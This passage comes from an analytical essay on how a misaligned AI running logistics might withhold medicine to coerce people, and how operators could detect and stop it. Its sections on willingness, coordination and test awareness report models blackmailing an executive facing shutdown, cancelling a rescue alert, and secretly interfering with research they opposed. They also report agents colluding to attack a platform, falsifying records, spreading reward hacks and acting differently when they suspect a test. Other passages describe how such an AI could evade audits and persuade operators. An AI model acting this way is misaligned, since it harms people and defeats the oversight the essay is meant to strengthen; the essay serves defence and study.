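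The specialists concluded that somebody had deliberately put locks in the software. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, reports that the locking conditions matched the locations of independent workshops in some trains and the dates of a planned overhaul in another. Poland's national computer emergency team found the analysis trustworthy. Newag denies installing any locks. Newag (2025) blames anomalies on unauthorised interference by hackers, although the company accepts in its lawsuit that the specialists installed no modified software. In that lawsuit, which reached court in August 2024, Newag seeks about €1.4 million from SPS and the specialists for copyright infringement. SPS has been preparing a counterclaim for the time its customers' trains stood idle, according to Krechetov and Savenkova. Poland's anti-corruption bureau began examining a contract for 17 Newag trains in March 2024 (CBA's *Inspection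 of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*).

Discouragingly for operators, the specialists in the Polish case left one train's fault unfixed even though they understood it. The train locks itself every November and December, and changing its program would have meant certifying the software again before the train could legally run.

Nobody in these cases made a demand. Stuxnet's creators wanted to cause damage, which didn't require the victim's cooperation. In California, the market paid the sellers automatically. If Dragon Sector is right about the trains, the locks would have made Newag's own workshops look more competent than their rivals without anyone threatening a railway. An AI could likewise benefit from a hidden restriction if the shortage itself led people to do what the AI wanted. Demands that look like technical advice are therefore more worrying than demands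 made through a consultant.

The deceptions also lasted longer than most of the region's stocks would, but they caused only intermittent trouble for most of the people affected. Californian blackouts usually lasted an hour or two in any one place, and passengers could travel on other trains. When the trouble became expensive for SPS, the company paid for an investigation and had an answer in two months. Stuxnet took much longer to uncover, but even two months is longer than the 33 days that the northern town's insulin would last.

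### How many orders would reveal the gap?

Suppose the wholesaler fills 95% of ordinary pharmacy orders, and the AI fills only 90% of orders from the towns it is targeting. An auditor takes the same number of orders from each group and tests whether the difference is bigger than chance would explain. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430.

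The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the AI treated both groups equally, the auditor would still find a significant difference about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true gap is five percentage points, the auditor will detect it four times out of five. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. With 430 orders from each group, the auditor would expect about 22 ordinary orders and 43 targeted ones to go unfilled.

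If ten targeted pharmacies each place 20 orders a day, the auditor has enough data in a little over two days. For a medicine that each pharmacy orders once a week, it would take 43 weeks. The size of the gap matters even more:

| Targeted orders filled, when 95% of ordinary orders are | Orders needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 94% | about 8,200 |
| 92.5% | about 1,470 |
| 90% | about 430 |
| 80% | about 70 |
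| 60% | about 20 |

Pharmacists would therefore notice a restriction severe enough to cause serious harm almost immediately, without any statistics. The test is more useful for detecting a small restriction that slowly empties the stockroom.

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows which towns to compare. If she doesn't, and checks 100 pharmacies one at a time, about five will look suspicious even if the AI treats them all fairly. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% takes a stricter threshold, which raises the number of orders needed on each side of every comparison from 430 to about 1,030. The AI could also keep changing its targets, but that would make it harder for people to learn which behaviour it was punishing.

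Orders may not fail independently either. If one missing van leaves 20 orders unfilled, the auditor has seen one failure rather than 20. Remote towns may get worse service for innocent reasons, such as bad roads, so she should compare them with similar towns or with their own records from before the AI arrived.

These checks are unreliable if the AI supplies the numbers. It could record undelivered boxes as delivered, or record a pharmacy's order for 30 boxes as an order for 20, so that a delivery of 20 looks complete. The counts have to come from the pharmacies' own records of what they ordered and received, kept on paper or in a system that the AI can't alter.

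### Counting boxes and comparing firms

A physical count is a strong check because altering a database doesn't change how many boxes are on the shelf. If a pharmacy starts the week with 30 boxes of insulin, receives 20 and dispenses 28, it should have 22 left. If the wholesaler's records show a delivery of 30, either ten boxes are missing or the records are wrong. The check is simpler at the warehouse. If the AI reports a national shortage and a worker finds 4,000 boxes in the cold store, the discrepancy needs an explanation. In a dense automated store, staff could use the local controls to fetch 50 randomly chosen bins.

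Comparing firms helps separate a real shortage from an invented one. The manufacturer knows how much insulin it shipped, and the wholesaler in the next region knows whether it is short too. Woźniak reports that an executive of another Polish railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that the company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains. The executive could offer this useful clue without reading any software.

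Both checks have weaknesses. A count made with scanners that the AI controls is no more reliable than the other records. An AI that knows when auditors are coming can fill every order that week, and current models often recognise when they are being tested. An auditor learns little from comparing firms if the same AI runs all of them or if, as in the invented region, there is only one supplier. A real shortage at the same time would hide a deliberate one, as California's drought did. Unannounced counts, recorded by hand, avoid several of these problems and take a few hours of staff time.

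### Could the AI talk operators out of disconnecting?

An operator who finds a discrepancy may well ask the AI to explain it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive such a conversation might be. In four experiments, 6,923 people exchanged text messages with either an AI or a person. On questions of British policy, AI models moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by 21p.

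The AI's advantage over debaters seems to come mainly from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

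Covert persuasion looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. If the same is true of operators, an AI would do better to argue openly against disconnection than to drop hints for months, but arguing openly would reveal that it had a preference.

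Knowing about that preference helps people resist. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy issues on which AI persuasion had previously worked well. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue. A plain label reduced it much less.

These experiments are only modest evidence about an engineer who controls a switch. The participants were mostly talking to a stranger about something they didn't have to act on, and the largest sum at stake was a pound. An engineer has colleagues and professional training, and she can inspect a warehouse in person. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no real-world evidence of large persuasive effects from AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that today's systems probably don't out-persuade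 professionals outside the lab.

Some of the reasons for comfort apply less well to the region, though. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people to hold a 14-minute text conversation without paying them, but dispatchers and engineers would be consulting the AI all day as part of their jobs. They would also remember years of good advice from it. The persuasive effects fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months in the same study, but an operator who agrees to wait another three weeks will have used up much of her stock before then. Models also sometimes attempt this kind of persuasion. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a model that went beyond its task during a security test that summer and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious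 code.

The AI would probably do best by offering a false but ordinary explanation for the missing boxes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models changed people's beliefs substantially whether they argued for a theory or against it. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which suggests that a colleague who had counted the boxes could undo much of the AI's deception of an operator if the two spoke before the stock ran out.

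The simplest defence is for managers to exclude the AI from their discussions. They could agree in advance to disconnect it if a stock discrepancy exceeds a certain size, before asking for explanations, and they could discuss the discrepancy in person or by telephone. If they need the AI's account, they could limit it to one short written statement, because speed and volume seem to make the AI persuasive.

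### Officials who don't know who attacked them

Proving that a shortage is deliberate doesn't identify who is responsible. Smith and colleagues describe a RAND exercise on a robot insurgency in which identifying the attacker was the main difficulty. The imagined cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and for the first half of the exercise, nobody told the participants who had done it.

Their preferred responses depended almost entirely on whom they suspected, and the responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They also wanted to know whether the attack was an accident, which would have changed their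 response.

Even after participants learned that AI agents were responsible, they had to guess what the agents wanted, because the agents never communicated. Some asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology. An AI that hid its demands this thoroughly would cause a great deal of confusion, but even officials who were willing to comply couldn't have given it what it wanted.

The exercise doesn't show how long real investigators would take, because its designers chose when to reveal the answer. It is better evidence of how people make decisions before they know the answer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which the scenario involved criminals exploiting a government-backed AI model. The first symptoms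 a wholesaler noticed might look much the same in either scenario.

Participants in the RAND exercise looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. They were also interested in switching off particular systems rather than everything at once.

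The wholesaler's managers have an easier version of this problem, because they don't have to decide whether to confront China. If the cause is a software fault, a criminal or a misaligned AI, they should take the delivery software offline and send the vans out with printed routes. They should keep it running only if the shortage is real, because disconnecting it would then slow deliveries that were already too small. So they should first send somebody into the cold store to count the insulin. If the boxes are there, they can load the vans while others find out why the insulin was held back.

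## What have tests and incidents shown about present AI systems?

The example of the invented region assumes that the AI is hostile. A real system would have to be willing to hurt people to get its way, and able to run the supplies and regain access if operators cut it off. It would also have to coordinate its copies at three companies and keep going for weeks while people resisted. A model could be very good at breaking into networks and still never withhold insulin, so willingness, technical ability, coordination and persistence each need separate evidence.

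### Willingness

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that gave 16 models from several developers access to email at imaginary companies. In the best-known scenario, emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to Fortune (2025).

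Another scenario came closer to throttling. The executive was trapped in an overheating server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The setup was "extremely contrived", as Anthropic said, because a few emails contained every fact the model needed and it had one obvious way to save itself and few others. A contrived test can still show that training hasn't firmly ruled something out. But Anthropic tested only parts of what throttling would require. The blackmail involved a demand but no supplies, and the models that cancelled the alert withheld help without demanding anything.

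Anthropic's newer models have almost stopped doing this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had been ordinary chat, which did little to prepare the models for situations where they could act on their own. The models seemed to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave as AIs in fiction often do. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

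Training on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to about 3%, but training so close to the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. This achieved the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better in broader tests. A logistics AI would face many situations unlike any test, so a low blackmail rate is only weak evidence that it would allocate insulin properly.

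Progress has also been uneven across developers. When an independent group reran the alert scenario in 2026, GPT-5.5 never cancelled the alert, while DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled it in all 100 runs.

In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model running experiments at an AI laboratory objected to one it considered wrong, but the project leader insisted on going ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but many openly blocked or altered the work without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one against particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank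 developers.

These models overrode people because they judged their own decisions to be better, not to gain power. A present system would more plausibly start withholding supplies for that reason than as part of a plan to dominate the region. Operators could also deal with this more easily in most cases, because an AI that announces its refusal alerts them to the need to disconnect it.

A few simulations have tested whether AI agents take resources that others need. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tested 11 models in 570 runs of 13 rounds each. The agents needed power to keep running. They could use a permitted supply, cooperate with one another, or break the rules by taking power that humans depended on. Some models almost never took the humans' power, others took it regularly, and several took it mainly when power was scarce.

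*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two AI agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. Four other models in the same comparison never attacked. Judging by the figures, each condition had just six trials, so GPT-4o attacked five times in the first and once in the second. The victims were other AI agents, and all of these models are more than a year old. The simulations are decent evidence that scarcity and wording can change what a model does, but poor evidence of how often a current model would take supplies from people.

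### Technical ability

The region's companies gave their AI access, so it wouldn't have to break in at the start, but it would have to do the job well enough to keep that access. In 2025, the company Andon Labs began testing this kind of ability with a simulated vending-machine business, in which a model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The best early models made money on average, but every model had runs that failed, often because it expected to sell goods that hadn't arrived yet. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was turning $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund it didn't pay, and it sold stock at a large mark-up to a competitor that had run short.

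That last sale is the closest any model in these tests came to using a shortage for gain, though the victim was another AI and the model had reason to think none of it was real. Anthropic has also had Claude run a real shop in its office. The shop lost money in its first months, but Lynch and colleagues now describe it as profitable. Running a medicine wholesaler with thousands of products is much harder than running a vending machine, but AI incompetence looks like a weaker protection than it did in early 2025.

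Hacking tests are relevant mainly to what would happen after operators disconnected the AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "Cooling Tower", a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. In spring 2026, The Decoder reported that no model had completed it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos had both got stuck in the office network before reaching the control system. By 13 May, Claude Mythos had completed the attack in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

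Models have since become much better at getting through office networks. AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, is a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy doesn't include an industrial control system, but a model that can solve it would probably get further in Cooling Tower than the spring models did.

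The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents on physical industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory it had built. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. The security company Frenos tested only planning, by giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking them to work out an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. Both firms sell security services, and Frenos didn't name the models.

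The best models already seem able to disrupt badly defended equipment. But these tests ended once the model had reached a system, moved something or written a plan. The region's AI would have to keep the northern towns short and the southern ones supplied for weeks, while people pulled out cables and loaded vans. Skill at breaking into networks would help it return through a forgotten maintenance link, but wouldn't help against a hand-operated switch with no network connection.

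### Coordination and persistence

The strongest evidence that AI agents can coordinate comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of them accidentally impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR. About 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

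The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Some agents sought out others that were unlikely to complete their own exercise and persuaded them to run risky experiments for the group. When the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions.

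Three copies of an AI at three companies could therefore probably coordinate, even if the companies had tried to keep them apart. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about the numbers because the agents that joined the message board weren't typical. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also had only six days at OpenAI, within limits the company had set, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

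The agents were less impressive at persisting. In a campaign of about five days, they never found the general method they wanted for fooling the scorer. Activity dropped sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of every attack coordinator that Wijk and colleagues could identify. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. As the disconnect objection would predict, it only had to close its own systems to the agents, without finding them or shutting them down. But agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Similarly, a wholesaler that disconnected its AI could secure its own building while the AI caused trouble at the utility.

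In a smaller incident at AISI the same month, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the activity about an hour after discovering it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a related problem. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal tests. Working around one obstacle shows only modest persistence, and nobody in these cases was fighting the agents for control of something the agents already held.

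Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When agents saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

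In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. The region's three copies might learn from one another in the same way if they shared a record of past decisions. If the utility's copy cut off a town to get its way and the record marked that as a success, the wholesaler's copy might treat it as permission. Operators could reduce this risk by keeping the records separate and clearing an AI's memory when they restart it.

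Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest warning and only two after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The rate of cheating therefore depends heavily on the model, though Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

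Some agents try to stop the others. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), which tbreak summarises, 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. After one found an exploit, the group cleared its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents warned others or filed complaints, but they could not enforce anything. An honest copy at the grocery distributor would be much more useful if it could reach a manager with the power to disconnect the others.

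All of this evidence concerns cheating on technical exercises. An agent that breaks a rule to pass a test may still be unwilling to let patients run out of medicine, and none of these experiments tested whether it would.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often recognise that they may be in a test. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. In the laboratory scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other developers did so in at most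 two. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the blackmail and alert scenarios because the model had recognised them so often. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company wrote that it didn't trust the tests to represent real behaviour.

Reassuring results in particular are weaker if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model completes 100 runs without a harmful act. If all 100 are informative, its true rate of harmful acts is probably below 3%. If the model suspected a test in 80 of them and always behaves well when it does, only the other 20 are informative, and they are compatible with a rate as high as 14%. Researchers can't solve this by discarding the runs in which the model voiced suspicion, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

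An AI's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. After AISI's July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. An AI in the region might similarly mistake real pharmacies for imaginary ones.

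### The missing experiment

None of these tests or incidents shows an AI keeping control of supplies while human operators try to take it back. A safe simulation could test that. It should study whether a model is willing to withhold supplies separately from whether it can resist the operators, because if the model never misbehaves, the operators will have nothing to practise against.

Researchers could use a software simulation to test whether a model would selectively restrict supplies. The model would run an imaginary wholesaler for 100 simulated days, with realistic orders and ordinary instructions. Halfway through half of the runs, it would receive news that the government planned to replace it. Researchers would check whether towns linked to that decision then received less than the stock allowed. Runs without the news would show how often the model undersupplies a town through poor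 forecasting. If 300 runs with the news produced no deliberate restriction, the true rate would probably be below 1% for similar situations in which the model hadn't detected the test.

Trials of whether staff could resist the throttling would need people and a building. A warehouse one-tenth the wholesaler's size would ship 1,000 order lines a day, all dummy boxes. Four pickers who each handled 150 lines a day by hand could just reach 60% of normal. The researchers would instruct the model to keep the northern pharmacies short for as long as it could, so the result wouldn't depend on its willingness. If the pharmacies started with one day's normal supply in stock, rationed sales to 60% of normal from the first day, and initially received hand deliveries at 20% of normal, they would at first draw 40% of a day's supply from stock each day. The stock would run out on the third day, so a two-week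 trial would be long enough to see whether staff could recover.

| Trial | What changes | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The software stops and does nothing else | Recovery time with no opponent |
| Open resistance | The model restricts the north, and staff know it | The delay that an opponent adds |
| Automation | As above, but the crane has no hand controls | Whether staff can still reach 60% |
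| Authority | As above with hand controls, but overrides need written approval | The delay that the rules add |
| Deception | Staff don't know whether the shortage is real | Days until somebody counts the boxes and disconnects the model |

The outage trial matters most for interpreting the rest, because every company described earlier has in effect run one by accident. Past outages would be a good guide to a hostile AI if staff took three days to recover from an outage and four from a resisting model, but badly misleading if they never recovered from the resisting model. Four repeats of each trial would take 40 weeks in a single building and would still reveal only large differences.

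The dangers are manageable if the warehouse is physically isolated. OpenAI's agents found one another although the company had meant to keep them apart, and AISI's test gave its agents access to the open internet. The warehouse should therefore have no outside connection, and its software should hold no real passwords or customer records. The crane would need guards and a speed limit, and a person with no other duties should stand at a manual power switch. Booz Allen's laboratory suggests that such a facility is practical. The researchers could publish recovery times and the defences that worked while keeping the model's methods private. They should also keep the transcripts out of training data so that later models don't learn how to resist from them.

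The model would probably recognise the warehouse as a test. That matters little in the resistance trials, where it is told to resist anyway, but it could make the results of the software runs misleading. A partial remedy is to have the model plan deliveries alongside a real wholesaler's dispatcher for several months, without the power to carry out its plans. Auditors could then compare its proposed allocations with the dispatcher's, including in weeks when the wholesaler was really considering replacing the model.
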